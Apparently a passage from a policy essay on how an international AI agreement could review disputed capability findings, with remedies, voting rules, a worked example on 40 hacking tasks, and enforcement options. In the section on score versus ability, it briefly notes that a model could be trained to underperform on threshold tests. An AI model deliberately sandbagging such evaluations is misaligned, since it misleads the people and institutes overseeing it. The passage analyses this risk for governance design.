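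The clause must also specify what happens while the body deliberates. The simplest rule leaves the finding in force. The alternative is a temporary halt under conditions like those in trade law, for example: "The review body may forbid release of the model, and its use in developing other models, for up to 56 days." Scher and colleagues let the head of the technical body make urgent changes to their computing limits at once, but a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. They set no expiry date for a pause on a training run.

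### What the body can order, and who votes

A reviewer who rejects a finding can send it back (lawyers call this a remand), order a new test or replace the finding with its own:

| Remedy | Illustration | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remand | "The institute shall issue a new finding within 14 days that answers the body's objections." | The reasoning is poor but the tests were adequate | The institute may reach the same conclusion with better prose |
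| Retest | "A team independent of both parties shall test the model within 28 days." | The tests were too weak to support any conclusion | It needs access to the model |
| Substituted finding | "The body's finding replaces the institute's and has the same effect." | The evidence already shows what the answer is | The host state loses control of a decision it may regard as its own |

An agreement should allow all three, because the right remedy depends on what was wrong. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council can respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending stronger action. Extra monitoring might suit an institute that made an honest mistake, but the other measures would punish a disagreement about evidence.

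Voting rules can make the rest of the clause ineffective. If decisions require consensus and the host state has a vote, it can block any decision to overturn its own finding. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI supported a body led by the United States with China as a member. Those two countries would often be reviewing findings from their own institutes or each other's.

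The WTO avoids this problem by adopting a panel's ruling unless every member, including the winner, votes against it. A similar clause for AI might read: "Five technical reviewers decide by majority. The parties may set the decision aside only by a two-thirds vote, in which neither the host state nor the requesting party takes part." This would separate the judgement about evidence from politics, though a powerful state might refuse to join on those terms.

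### An invented dispute about 40 hacking tasks

Suppose an agreement sets its cyber threshold at 50% success on 40 expert hacking tasks and requires a halt if a model reaches it. The host state's institute allows $100 of computing per task. The model completes 17 tasks, or 42.5%, and the institute declares it below the threshold. The developer then gives another state's institute access to the same version. That institute allows $1,000 per task, the model completes 23, or 57.5%, and the second state requests a review.

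Forty tasks are too few to settle the matter. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the error in a success rate, runs from 28.5% to 57.8% for the first run and from 42.2% to 71.5% for the second, so both intervals include 50%. These intervals treat the 40 tasks as a sample of all the similar tasks an attacker might attempt.

The totals also don't prove that the larger budget helped, so the reviewer needs to compare the runs task by task. If the model completed the same 17 tasks again and six more, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a split that lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time if the budget made no difference. But if it completed 12 new tasks and failed six that it had completed before, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 24% of the time.

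### The dispute under five standards

Under **total deference**, the finding stands because the competent institute issued it, and the second run is irrelevant. Other governments must then rely on the institute's independence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such an arrangement might not change any result, but a foreign government that had promised total deference could not check whether it had.

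**Process-based review.** The outcome depends on the testing protocol. If the protocol allowed a budget of $100 and the institute kept proper records, the finding stands. If it required testers to keep raising the budget until scores stopped improving, the institute broke the protocol and the finding is returned to the institute. This approach is weak when a protocol becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues note that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on an important test, and a larger budget could do the same. The protocol should therefore require institutes to reconsider a finding when credible new results appear.

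**The WTO-style test.** The institute can pass the first two steps easily, because it relied on a logged run and competent evaluators would recognise its method. At the third step, the reviewer checks whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. The evidence supports "The model scored below 50%" but not "The model cannot complete half of such tasks", because the institute's own interval extends to 57.8% and it tried only one budget. The reviewer would uphold the finding if the threshold refers to the score, and would probably send it back if the threshold refers to ability. In either case, the reviewer could not declare that the model had crossed the threshold. A lenient reviewer might accept the $100 budget as a respectable choice and stop there.

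**Independent retesting.** A third team tests the model at the larger budget with its own tools, and the answer depends on what it finds. Another 40 tasks might well leave the matter open. In a one-sided test at 95% confidence, 14 or fewer successes would show that the true rate is below 50%, and 26 or more would show that it is above. Any result from 15 to 25 would be inconclusive. With 160 tasks, the inconclusive range narrows to between 70 and 90 successes, or roughly 44% to 56%, so a repeat of the 57.5% score would establish a crossing. But somebody would have to write 120 new expert tasks as hard as the original 40, because easier or harder tasks would change the threshold.

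Under **de novo review**, the least deferential and most expensive standard to apply, the review body decides for itself. It should not combine the two runs into 40 successes in 80 attempts, or 50%, because the model had a different budget in each. The body has to decide which budget matters. If the threshold is meant to protect against criminal groups that can easily spend $1,000 on a target, the second run is the better evidence. That run suggests that the model crossed the threshold but does not establish it with 95% confidence. Unless the body runs a larger test, the result still depends on who bears the burden of proof.

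### Measured score or true ability

The phrase "50% success on 40 expert cyber tasks" could refer to the score itself or to the ability that the score is supposed to measure. The choice between these readings affects the result at least as much as the standard of review does:

| What the threshold means | Who bears the burden | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score at the institute's chosen budget | Makes no difference | Not crossed, because 17 is below 20 |
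| The highest score that any qualified tester obtains | Makes no difference | Crossed, because 23 is above 20 |
| True ability at the larger budget | The challenger must show a crossing with 95% confidence | Not crossed, because 23 is below 26 |
| True ability at the larger budget | The institute must show there was no crossing with 95% confidence | Treated as crossed, because 23 is above 14 |

A threshold based on the score is quick to apply and leaves little to argue about once the agreement fixes the budget and the number of runs. Otherwise, testers can influence the result. Suppose a model's true success rate is 42.5% and its results on different tasks are independent. It would still score 20 or more in about one run in five, so a state that could repeat the test often enough would eventually record a crossing. A developer could also train a model to do badly on those tasks, or the model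 could do well because it had seen them before.

A threshold based on ability is closer to what the states are worried about, but it leaves a wide range of scores in which the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The standard of proof matters as well. A reviewer who started by considering every success rate equally likely would put the chance of a true rate above 50% at about 17% after the first run and about 83% after the second. If the reviewer only had to decide which answer was more likely, the finding would be below 50% after the first run and above it after the second. But even a 17% chance is far above the 4.8% at which halting became the better choice in the earlier example.

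States could combine the two readings by defining the threshold as an ability and using the score to decide who has to prove what:

*Illustration: "A model crosses the threshold if its true success rate on tasks of this kind is 50% or more, with the computing budget of a well-funded criminal group. If it completes 15 or more of the 40 reference tasks, the parties shall presume that it has crossed unless a larger test shows otherwise."*

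Under this wording, the institute's own score of 17 would have triggered a larger test before anyone complained. A model with a true rate of 50% would escape the presumption only about 4% of the time. But some weaker models would also face the larger test, including about a fifth of those with a true rate of 30%. That seems acceptable if the larger test takes weeks and the states allow limited use of the model in the meantime.

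### If the state refuses the result

The host state might let the developer continue even after the retest confirms the crossing and the body orders a halt. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, member states are ultimately responsible for enforcing a pause, so enforcement would fall to the same government that had refused it. The paper discusses ways for others to apply pressure. Cloud providers could deny computing power to a developer that breaks the rules, and under Trager's plan certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. These measures would hurt a developer that depends on foreign data centres or customers much more than one with enough of both at home.

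The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further. It begins with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it lets states sabotage AI development or use military force against AI hardware if they have "credible evidence" of prohibited work towards superintelligence. The council checks afterwards whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. A disputed hacking score would not be credible evidence of such work. But if an agreement attached similar powers to a capability threshold, an ambiguous test result would be much more dangerous, because a government could present its own run of 23 out of 40 as credible evidence.

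A clause should therefore match the response to what the body has established. If the body has found only that an institute's reasoning was inadequate, it should order a retest or a short halt. Trade measures should require a final finding that the model crossed the threshold. For example, the clause could read, "If the host state does not carry out a final halt order within seven days, each other party shall bar the model from sale and from data centres on its territory."

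This would limit the model's spread while it ran on the developer's own servers, but it would not recall weights the developer had already released. It might not persuade the host state either, since the European Communities kept their hormone ban through years of American tariffs. The body could also stop deferring to that state's institute and require an independent retest of each new model before other parties allowed it to be sold or hosted. The host state would not have to consent to this, but the developer would still have to supply the models.
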